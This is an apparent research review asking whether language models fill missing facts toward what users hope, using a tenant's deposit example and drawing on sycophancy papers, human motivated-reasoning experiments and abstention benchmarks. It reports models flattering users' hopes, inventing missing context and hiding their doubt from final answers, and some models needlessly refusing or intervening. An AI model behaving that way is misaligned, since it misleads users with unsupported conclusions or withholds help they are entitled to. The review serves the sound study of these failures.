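# Do language models fill missing facts in the direction the user hopes?

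## What it means to fill a missing fact in the direction a user hopes

People who ask a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude for advice often leave out a fact that the answer depends on. The model can ask for the fact or answer without it. If it answers, it may assume a version of the fact, and that version may be the one the user hopes is true. Users would have trouble noticing this bias because the reply can be consistent with everything they wrote and reaches the conclusion they wanted.

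Take a tenant who writes that she told her landlord she was leaving and hopes to get her deposit back. Her contract, she adds, requires written notice 30 days ahead. She does not say when she gave notice or how. Suppose, to keep the case simple, that the flat is undamaged, she owes no rent, and the deposit turns on the notice alone. A model could reply in four ways:

- It asks when she told the landlord and whether she did so in writing.
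- It answers for each case: with written notice at least 30 days ahead she should get the deposit back, and without it the landlord may have grounds to keep some or all of it.
- It assumes valid notice, tells her that the landlord owes her the money, and drafts a request for it.
- It assumes invalid notice and tells her that she has probably lost the deposit.

Both assumptions go beyond her message. The word "told" slightly suggests a conversation, but people also say they told someone by email. Assuming valid notice is a mistake even if she did post a letter six weeks ahead, because the model had no way of knowing that. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) apply the same standard to models that change their answers in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They judge a change by the support available at the time, because an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.

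### Gaps, cues and shifts

A *gap* is a fact that the answer depends on and that the prompt, the text the model receives, neither states nor settles. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by describing a problem as a set of variables, the rules that connect them, and the values known so far. If every possible combination of values for the unknown variables gives the same answer, the answer is known. Otherwise the problem is underspecified, and its degree *k* is the smallest number of further variables that would settle the answer whatever their values are. For the tenant, *k* is 2, because the answer can depend on both the form of the notice and its date. One question may still be enough in practice, because if she only mentioned her plans on the stairs, the date no longer matters.

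*Gap-filling* means answering as if a missing fact were known, whether or not the reply states the assumption. Here, "assumes" describes a model's text, not what goes on inside the model. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined deep research agents, which search for sources and write answers, and sorted their replies to underspecified queries into three groups: Unaware, Assume and Ask. Unaware, where the agent answers without recognising that anything is missing, was the most frequent for every agent. Stating the assumption is better for the tenant, who can then correct it. But a model could state every assumption and still always choose the pleasant one, and these labels don't show whether an assumption was pleasant.

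A *preference cue* is anything in the prompt or in stored context that shows which answer the user would welcome. Here it is the tenant's hope of getting her deposit back. A *neutral control* is the same request with that cue removed or balanced. With the cue removed, the request states that she told her landlord she was leaving and that the contract requires written notice 30 days ahead, then ends with the question of where she stands. Removing the cue may not be enough in this case, because most tenants want their deposits back and a model could infer the hope from a request that never mentions it.

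The *directional shift* is the change in the model's answer, or in the probability of an answer, when the cue is reversed and everything else stays the same. For example, the cue is reversed if the same tenant changes her mind about moving and now hopes the answer is "invalid" so that she can stay. The same fact is missing in both cases.

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the shift is a difference in how often it gives each answer. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) treats each sampled answer as an implicit completion of the missing information, which fits the deposit case well. In an invented example with 100 replies to each version, one model treats the notice as valid 70 times when the tenant wants her deposit, 45 times in the neutral version and 40 times when she wants to stay. Its directional shift is 30 points, most of it due to the hope for the deposit. Another model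 treats the notice as valid 70 times in each version. It fills gaps just as readily, and its usual answer suits the tenant who wants her deposit, but her hope did not influence it. Someone who read only the replies to the first version could not distinguish the two models.

### Hope and belief

"I hope I get it back" is a different kind of remark from "I'm fairly sure I gave enough notice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) gives the standard account, on which hoping for something means desiring it and believing it possible. Many philosophers hold that hope in this sense doesn't depend on how likely the outcome is, so a patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. The tenant's hope is therefore very weak evidence about whether she gave enough notice. If anything, it suggests doubt, since someone with a dated copy of her letter would probably mention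 it.

Unlike a hope, a user's belief can be evidence, as when the tenant remembers giving notice. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so a model that moves towards it may only be updating sensibly. They ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's prediction, and with the same prediction from the user. They measure sycophancy as how much further the model moves for the user than for the third party. The comparison suits forecasts better than facts about the user's own life, where she is a better witness than the third party.

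Evidence from Shapira and colleagues suggests that rather little of a stated belief's effect on a model's answer comes from a tendency to please the user, at least for factual questions. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with a claim inserted in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. Credible outside sources swayed the models far more often than the user did, though the user swayed them more often than a neutral third party. The user's claim had about the same effect when the model was told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. In a further comparison, which included corrections as well as errors, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. They conclude that the models treat an assertion as evidence and give it too much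 weight.

If that is right, results about beliefs may not carry over to hopes at all. A hope asserts nothing about the notice, so it gives the model almost no evidence to update on. A model might always adopt a confident user's belief but never fill in the answer a hopeful user wants, or the reverse.

In people, at least, an experiment can separate the effect of desire from that of belief. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Among the 811 they kept for analysis, 314 wanted Donald Trump but expected Hillary Clinton. Participants then read polling evidence that favoured one candidate or the other. They shifted their expectations further towards the evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whichever candidate they had expected to win.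 This shows that desire can act separately from belief. But the experiment gave participants evidence, whereas the tenant's message leaves a fact out, so it doesn't show how desire affects what people fill in when a fact is missing.

### Facts and intentions

Suppose the tenant now asks for a letter to her landlord and does not say whether it should be friendly or stern. The missing information is about what she wants, so her wishes are the best evidence for it. If she mentions that she hopes to stay on good terms, the model should write a friendly letter. The same letter may also need the date on which she gave written notice. Her hopes are not evidence of that date, so the model would be wrong to rely on them and write that she gave notice on 1 March.

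In research on clarification, *LHAW* (2026) draws a similar distinction between semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings, and underspecification, where nobody can complete the task without some critical piece of information. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because the critical information may itself be about what the user wants. Much of the guidance on clarification concerns only the user's intentions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) warns that making a single best guess at an ambiguous query forces hidden assumptions about the user's intent. In the October 2025 version of its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. A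 model could follow that advice and understand what the tenant wants, but still invent a valid notice for her.

### Behaviours that look similar

Directional gap-filling differs from flattery, which is praise for the user, for instance for how maturely the tenant has handled her landlord. A model can flatter her and still ask for the date, or fill the gap in her favour in a businesslike tone. Directional gap-filling also differs from giving way under challenge, in which the model tells her that the notice had to be in writing and then backs down when she protests. It can happen in the first reply, without any pressure from the user.

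Plain invention is harder to distinguish from filling a fact in the direction a user hopes. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only parts of a question. When not told to stay within the material, claude-haiku-4-5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and llama3.1:8b on 90%, even though no user was hoping for a particular answer. An unfounded assumption in a reply to the tenant is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself.

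Models can also lean one way regardless of what the user hopes. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared advice to users who leaned opposite ways on the same question. On student debt and drug pricing, all six of Grok's replies to each question opened with "No", whichever side the user favoured. A model that always favours tenants would give this tenant the hoped-for answer every time without shifting its answers towards what the user hopes.

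### Where definitions of sycophancy put unstated premises

The usual name for the wider family is *sycophancy*: favouring what users believe, want or think of themselves at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The word covers a great deal. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour by whether it concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. The largest group, 44 papers, covers models that contradict a correct answer in the direction of a user's error. Only 11 cover the implicit version, in which the model carries on without correcting a flawed premise. Another 16 cover implicit favouring of a subjective position, for example by leaving out alternatives. (A paper can appear in several groups.)

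The deposit reply falls between those two implicit groups. Whether the notice was valid can be verified, but the premise is unknown rather than flawed, and the tenant never stated it. The reply goes wrong by omitting the other case. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Individual experts disagreed a good deal, but on average they rated implicit favouring of a user's position (1.20) about as sycophantic as explicit favouring (1.13). They would probably consider the deposit reply sycophantic too, though none of the 24 behaviours was filling in a missing fact.

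The grouping matters because scores on one behaviour poorly predict scores on another. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues, Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether models validate users and accept their framing when giving advice.

A definition that fits the tenant better comes from Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

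- User cue: the user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or self-image.
- Alignment shift: the model moves towards that cue, which includes proceeding as if a premise were true.
- Normative degradation: the move makes the reply worse as a piece of reasoning, for example through unwarranted certainty or the omission of relevant alternatives.

The reply need not be false. An answer that assumes the notice was valid because the tenant hopes to get her deposit back meets all three conditions. It fits less well into the paper's list of mechanisms. The closest is "premise endorsement", which means accepting and building on the user's flawed assumptions. In the paper's example, a job applicant writes that the interview went well, so he is obviously the strongest candidate, and the model bases its salary advice on that claim. The applicant stated the premise himself, whereas in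 the tenant's case the model supplied it to match her hope.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit, though it takes a different approach. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement and accepts that models should respect genuine preferences. A grader labels each user claim, and the labels include "unsupported" and "unverifiable". If the tenant had written "I gave proper notice", the grader could label that claim, but it has nothing to check when a user only expresses a hope.

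An alignment shift is also hard to establish from a single reply, which can show agreement but not movement. Li and colleagues therefore wrote neutral and reversed versions of their prompts. In one original, a user insists that everyone at a meeting disliked her idea. In the neutral version, the user says that people were quiet afterwards and asks how to interpret that. The original doesn't mention the silence, so the two prompts differ in more than the cue. The team also did not collect model replies to compare. In their pilot, three annotators labelled 48 synthetic exchanges. Agreement was highest on degradation (0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and lowest on whether a user cue was present (0.46). Studies of subtle hopes will probably have difficulty with that judgement too.

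### Three ingredients of a direct test

A direct test of directional gap-filling needs a fact that is really missing, a sign of what the user hopes, and a neutral control.

The missing fact must be one the model can't work out from the prompt or its training. Otherwise, a wrong answer means the model abandoned something it knew. Huang and colleagues ensure this by hiding values from a complete problem and checking that several answers remain possible. The cue must express a wish without adding evidence, which rules out "I'm sure I did it properly". *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) notes that tests of stated beliefs can use the model's own earlier answer as a baseline, while studies of everyday advice often use human judgments. Models and people differ on moral questions for many reasons, so a difference between them need not be sycophancy. Comparing the model's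 answer with its own answer to the same request without the hope avoids that problem.

| Work | Missing fact | Sign of what the user hopes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, by construction | None | No cue to control for |
| *When the Knowledge Runs Out* | Yes, missing from the material supplied | None | No cue to control for |
| Shapira and colleagues | No, the questions have known answers | Stated belief | Same question without the claim |
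| Atwell and colleagues | In part, the outcomes are uncertain | Stated belief | No opinion, and a third party's opinion |
| Li and colleagues | In some items | Mixed, often a belief | Written, but without model replies |

None of these five studies has all three ingredients. Atwell and colleagues come closest, because one of their tasks asks the model to predict how an unfinished conversation will end, and the text does not determine the ending. The same design would come much nearer to the tenant's case if the user said "I hope they reach a deal" instead of "I think they will", and if a matching version had the user hope the talks fail.

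## Human studies of framing and wishful judgment, and their repetition on language models

Psychologists were testing how wishes affect judgment decades before language models existed, and many tests of models borrow their designs. Some of the psychologists' experiments also left out a fact and recorded how people filled it in, so they resemble the example of the tenant's deposit more closely than most studies of models do.

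### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence then available and distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. On her account, both kinds of goal work by influencing which beliefs and rules people apply to a problem. People who want accuracy choose the ones that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion choose the ones most likely to lead to it. A recent review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), still uses this distinction but treats the conditions under which motivated reasoning occurs as an open question.

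According to Kunda, people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. A student who wants to think she will do well may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, without realizing that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different conclusion.

What people already know limits wishful judgment. In one experiment that Kunda describes, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led some participants to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was beneficial. But the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

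If known facts limit wishful judgment, people should judge more wishfully when facts are missing, and two studies in Kunda's review suggest that they do. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found that people are more likely to see themselves as above average on ambiguous traits than on clear-cut ones. The tendency shrank when participants had to use a specific definition of the trait. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) had participants watch a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. Participants liked their expected date better than the other two, rated that person's character more positively and were more confident in those ratings. A short tape shows little of a person's character, so participants were probably filling in much of it themselves.

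Kunda also takes seriously the objection, raised by critics in the 1970s, that people may reach a flattering conclusion because their existing beliefs make it plausible, not because they want it to be true. A student with a record of good marks has reason to expect more of them. The same objection applies to a model that assumes the tenant gave valid notice, since tenants who know the rule may usually follow it. Researchers can answer the objection by randomly assigning which outcome the person or user hopes for.

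### One case file, two sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students and gave both members of each pair the same 27 pages about a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. The students earned money or course credit for a close guess, so they had a reason to be accurate. The judge had awarded $30,560.

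Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. In those pairs, the difference was $4,676 (standard error $6,091), which was not distinguishable from zero. They also settled 96% of the time, compared with 65% of the first group.

The instruction to list weaknesses also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect. Some students may just have adjusted their guesses as the text suggested. But Babcock and colleagues had found in earlier work that telling people about the bias made no difference. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

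*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment with the same case file. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and guessed the award. The researchers reasoned that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate already made. Kunda reports something similar for accuracy goals. In Tetlock's experiments, telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they heard this before they saw the information.

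The effect of timing may be small. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, people who knew their role before they read were again less likely to settle. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless count the replication as a success. They also found that the weight people gave to arguments for their own side accounted for the whole effect of knowing the role, which fits Kunda's view that wishes affect judgement through the reasons people select.

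Spamann (2024) found a larger split among law students randomly assigned to sides. More than half of those on the petitioner's side predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those on the other side. Students who played a justice, a neutral role, fell in between. The bias outlasted the role, so Spamann thinks "role-induced bias" may be a better name for it than "motivated reasoning". People who have looked for one side's arguments may keep finding them persuasive after they no longer have a stake in the outcome. Likewise, telling a model to act as the user's lawyer is different from telling it what the user hopes.

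Spamann's experiment has the three things needed to test how people fill in an unknown: an outcome that participants don't know, a side that gives them a reason to want one answer, and a neutral group. Its case materials contain evidence about the outcome, whereas the tenant's message contains almost no information about her notice. The additional evidence may not reduce bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that more complex background information made negotiators' views of a fair outcome more self-serving in simulated wage negotiations, perhaps because it gave each side more to choose from.

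### Seeing and expecting what one wants

In *See What You Want to See*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) told participants that a computer would show either a letter or a number, which would decide whether they drank orange juice or an unappetising green smoothie. The computer then briefly displayed a shape that could be read equally well as a B or a 13. Participants tended to report whichever reading gave them the juice. They could have been lying to get it, so later experiments in the series used eye movements and word-recognition tasks, which are harder to fake, and found the same tendency.

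In the drinks experiment, a fact is missing and the cue to which answer people prefer can be reversed. Its result would suggest that people readily fill in missing facts in their own favour, but the evidence that preferences also affect judgments of probability is weaker. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. Most of the support came from one type of experiment, in which people predict whether the next card drawn from a deck will be a marked one. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. Results from other types of experiment were mixed, and people showed little bias when they had to state a probability.

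*The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (Windschitl, Smith, Rose and Krizan, 2010) suggests that people may judge the odds realistically but still guess in the direction they want when they have to make a guess that feels arbitrary. Five experiments supported this explanation. If something similar holds for models, a model could give the tenant's notice a 50% chance of being valid whatever she hopes, but still write "your notice was valid" more often when she wants her deposit back. A test that asked only for probabilities would not detect this.

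The account is incomplete, because desire also affected stated expectations in the election study by Tappin and colleagues. But those participants had new evidence to respond to, in the form of polls, unlike someone drawing from a shuffled deck.

### The disease problem as a gap

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by how the same content is worded. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group saw these options:

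- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds probability that nobody will be saved.

Another group saw the same programmes described by deaths:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-third probability that nobody will die, and a two-thirds probability that 600 people will die.

In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people avoiding risk when they think about gains and seeking it when they think about losses. Since 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead, the two groups faced the same choice, and many readers have taken the reversal as plainly irrational.

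However, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and "400 people will die" leaves out what happens to the other 200, while the gambles give outcomes for all 600. Participants therefore have to fill in part of the certain option. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" should prefer the certain option, which saves 200 and possibly more. Someone who takes "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400" should prefer the gamble. On those readings, the typical choices are sensible in both groups.

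Kühberger (1995), in *The Framing of Decisions: A New Look at Old Problems*, tested this by stating the certain options in full, so that people read what would happen to all 600. The framing effect disappeared. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, changed only how exact the numbers were. The effect vanished when the wording was "exactly 200" and returned when it was "at least 200". In another experiment, most people who saw the usual wording said they had understood it as "at least".

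Chick, Reyna and Corrin (2016) disagree in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*. They used instructions, worked examples and quizzes to teach participants that the unmentioned people meet the opposite fate, then gave them the standard problems. Participants who understood this still showed a strong framing effect. Wording can evidently change how people fill the gap, and that can be enough to change their choices, but it does not seem to be the only cause of the framing effect.

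This effect doesn't require a wish, since participants in both groups presumably want as many people as possible to live, yet those told about deaths fill the gap with more deaths. Wording could therefore produce false results in tests of language models. "I hope I get my deposit back" and "I'm afraid I'll lose my deposit" express the same preference in opposite terms. If a model assumes valid notice after one and invalid notice after the other, it is responding to the frame. Among people, at least, framing and taking a side can have separate effects. *Decision making in civil disputes* (Gilliland and Dunn, 2008) found that a positive frame made litigants in simulated disputes more willing to settle, whether they were plaintiffs or defendants.

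### What a choice of words gives away

It can be reasonable to respond to a difference in wording alone. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that speakers don't choose between logically equivalent descriptions at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, and half full if it was empty. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore infer that the glass is more likely to have been full before, although both phrases describe the same amount of water. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

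Sher and McKenzie's argument complicates the standard for the tenant's case, because what she hopes and how she says so could both be evidence about whether her notice is valid. How far a model may shift its estimate depends on how strong that evidence is. Suppose 60% of tenants with valid notice would write a hopeful message like hers, as would 50% of tenants without it. If valid and invalid notice were equally likely to begin with, her message would raise the probability of valid notice from 50% to about 55%. A model that moved to 80% would have gone much further than her words justify. The argument therefore allows for an unbiased shift toward the answer she hopes for, but only a small one when the evidence is weak, and it doesn't justify stating the guess as a fact.

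### Four political studies repeated on ten models

Language models show some of the biases that psychologists have found in people. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models on 30 biases, including the framing effect, and found evidence of every bias in at least some models. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a management decision that differ in one deliberate way. The models they used are now old, and most of the biases on such lists don't depend on what anyone wants.

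Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, looked at motivated reasoning itself. They took four studies of American political opinion, published between 2013 and 2016 with 8,558 participants in all, and put the same materials to ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. The models received no persona, meaning no instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. The human studies had these designs and results:

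- **Energy law.** People read a summary of a 2007 US energy act. Those told that they would have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. Those told to justify their opinion did not differ from the control group.
- **Fracking and carbon nanotubes.** Information that politicised the science lowered support. Warnings, corrections and prompts to be accurate raised it again.
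- **Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill.** People followed their party, in their opinions and in how strong they found the arguments, but only after reading that the parties were polarised on the issue.
- **Tax cuts and an education bill.** Party endorsements, polarisation and personal stakes all affected support and ratings of the arguments.

The four studies have 73 conditions in total, and Pate and colleagues requested 3,574 responses from each model. They checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same in the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Where the original results were split by party, they compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left.

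The match was poor. Of the 40 possible comparisons between a model and a study, 22 had enough responses, and only three of those showed a statistically significant positive correlation. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. The models matched people somewhat better when judging arguments. On drilling and immigration, six of the seven models with enough data had moderate, significant correlations with people's ratings of the arguments, but on taxes and education none did. Asking five of the models to explain their reasoning produced more answers but did not bring them closer to people's opinions.

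There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Many responses were missing because the models did not answer, sometimes on the grounds that an AI has no opinions on such issues. Claude 4.5 Haiku skipped so many questions that it was left out of every comparison. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt contained the directional cue, so the cue did affect its behaviour, but a correlation between opinions does not measure that effect. The models expressed almost unanimous support for fracking and nanotubes in every condition, which left little variation to compare. Most of the ten models were small, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

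The biggest problem is the cue, an instruction to justify one's party affiliation. It works on people because they have a party to defend, and a model without a persona has none, so it is unsurprising that the instruction did not affect the model the way it affected partisans.

### Models with a political persona

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) gave eight models personas that varied in political affiliation and other traits. The models had to tell true headlines from false ones and interpret numerical evidence, tasks with correct answers. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read evidence on gun control correctly when the correct reading suited the persona's politics. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed. A lawyer's role can also matter. According to Pate and colleagues,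 models produced different results when Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) gave them an occupation and a goal.

Pate and colleagues also gave models personas, using ten characteristics, including party, ideology and income, in the proportions of the original sample. The models' answers changed but still did not match people's, and no correlation with the human results reached 0.24. This contradicts Dash and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the persona test covered only fracking and nanotubes, where the models had supported nearly everything, and it asked for opinions, while Dash and colleagues asked questions that a model could get wrong.

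It is also unclear whether a persona gives a model anything like a motive. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reported that ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tasks when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. The model was reproducing a stereotype, not trying to fail. A model told to answer as a conservative or a liberal may likewise be reproducing a stereotype of how such people read evidence about guns.

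### Why a failure to imitate people settles little about users

In the human experiments and the persona studies, the respondent both has the wish and makes the judgment, as when the plaintiff wants a large award and predicts one. When the tenant writes to a model, she has the wish and the model makes the judgment. A model with no political loyalties that ignored every instruction to defend a party could still tell users what they hope to hear, because its training rewarded answers that people liked. The replication could not detect this, since its prompts described policies and party positions but included no user who hoped for a particular answer.

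Its measure, Kendall's tau, would have been unsuited to detecting a shift towards the user's side anyway, because it compares a whole pattern of results with the human pattern. A model that always moved ten points towards the user's side could still correlate poorly with people, who also react to polarisation and personal stakes. Close agreement with people might only mean that the model had learned how voters behave, or had seen the published studies in training, a possibility that Pate and colleagues raise. They don't settle on a cause for the mismatch between models and people, but name sycophancy as one possibility.

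The gun-control result doesn't establish a bias towards users either. Telling a model "you are a conservative" assigns it an identity, while "I'm a conservative" describes the person it is helping, and a model may treat the two differently. A researcher could easily adapt the lawsuit experiment to test the second situation by giving a model the same 27 pages each time, having the user say that she is the plaintiff, the defendant or a student with no stake in the case, and asking what the judge awarded. If the model guessed more for plaintiffs than for defendants, the difference would have to come from what it had been told about the user.

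## What models do with missing facts when the user shows no preference

A user's hope can affect how a model fills a gap only if the model fills it. If models always asked the tenant when and how she gave notice, her hopes would have little influence on what they assumed. Researchers have measured how often models answer without asking, mostly using requests that omit a fact or a detail of what the user wants. Almost none of these studies include a cue about which answer the user would prefer.

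### Answering without a key detail

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain, meaning hold back a definitive answer, when they should. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions. In the paper's example, a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. A model can abstain by asking for the weight or by saying that the dose depends on it.

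One of their categories, "underspecified context", covers questions like the tenant's, which are clear but lack the details needed to answer them. The team made more of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They also removed all the patient information from a set of medical questions, and models almost never abstained on those.

Model size made little difference on average, with the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama model abstaining about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the intermediate versions of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers had released from different stages of training. Training improved abstention in most categories but made it worse for underspecified context, most sharply when the model learned from example answers. The team suggests that those examples rarely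 lacked context, so the model had little chance to learn what to do when context was missing.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did even worse. The team found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two of them than in the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models often invented the missing context. They expressed doubt more often in their working than in their final answers, so some of that doubt never reached the user. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

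The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models have the same problem. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models that did very well on solvable questions abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. The paper also found that a model can recognise that information is missing and still give a definitive answer. The right reward in training can reduce this effect of reasoning, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), and *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) reports gains from rewarding models for asking, answering conditionally or abstaining.

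### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* measured separately whether models recognise ambiguous questions and whether they ask for clarification. It gave ten older models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, nine models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4 flagged 15%. When given only the question, each model asked for clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones.

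The contrast overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because most of them also flagged many questions that had only one reading. GPT-4.1 called 76% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 52% of the unambiguous ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 70% and 68%, so it could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Some of the replies that didn't ask a clarifying question were also harmless. For example, a reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would count as an answer without a question, although it assumes nothing about which film the user meant.

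Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask clarifying questions. The rate of such questions on ambiguous items fell for eight of the ten models, reached zero for four, and was never higher than 2.4%. The passages did little to help models recognise ambiguity, and seem to have acted as a sign that the question had an answer. If the same thing happens with documents that users supply, a tenant who pastes in her whole contract may be less likely to be asked when she gave notice, even though the contract can't show that.

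### When newer models ask and when they assume

A model could avoid guessing by asking about every missing fact, but it would be tiresome to use. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines when a question is necessary. For example, when a group is choosing a flat and one of its preferences is unknown, the model should act if the same flat is best whatever that preference is. If there is an acceptable flat for each possible preference, but no single flat is acceptable for all of them, the model should ask. If no flat meets the group's requirements whatever the preference is, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to those requirements, because asking about the preference wouldn't help.

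OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.57% of 4,320 such tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it could simply have acted. The other 18 were among the 2,160 tasks that required a question or a change to the requirements. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on tasks where it could have acted. On these tasks, both models intervened needlessly much more often than they failed to intervene when they should have.

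That is a large improvement on the older models, but the prompt made the task easier by listing four possible decisions, two of which were to ask a question. This is closer to asking a model whether a question is ambiguous than to seeing whether it points out the ambiguity unprompted. The errors also depended on how the prompt described the required answer. On a separate set of paired tasks, where one called for action and the other for intervention, GPT-6 Astra got both right 77% of the time, and 98% of the time when the prompt spelled out the required content and format.

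Slightly older models still tended to make assumptions when they weren't given a list of options. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous requests without mentioning the ambiguity. For example, a request about "senior" employees could mean the oldest, the highest in rank or the longest-serving. A simulated user had one reading in mind, answered relevant questions and corrected wrong assumptions. Both models usually answered straight away. Depending on the dataset, only 19% to 38% of their conversations had no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions.

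Much of that failure rate follows from the design, because each request appeared once for every reading. On the general-knowledge dataset, 1,142 questions became 3,649 conversations, so a model that never asked and always picked one sensible reading would be right first time in about 31% of them. GPT-5.4 did about as well, with a clean conversation 32% of the time. This suggests that its guesses were reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model was willing to ask.

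Telling a model to ask questions is at best a partial remedy. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity reduced wrong assumptions on that dataset from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the share of clean conversations fell to 25%.

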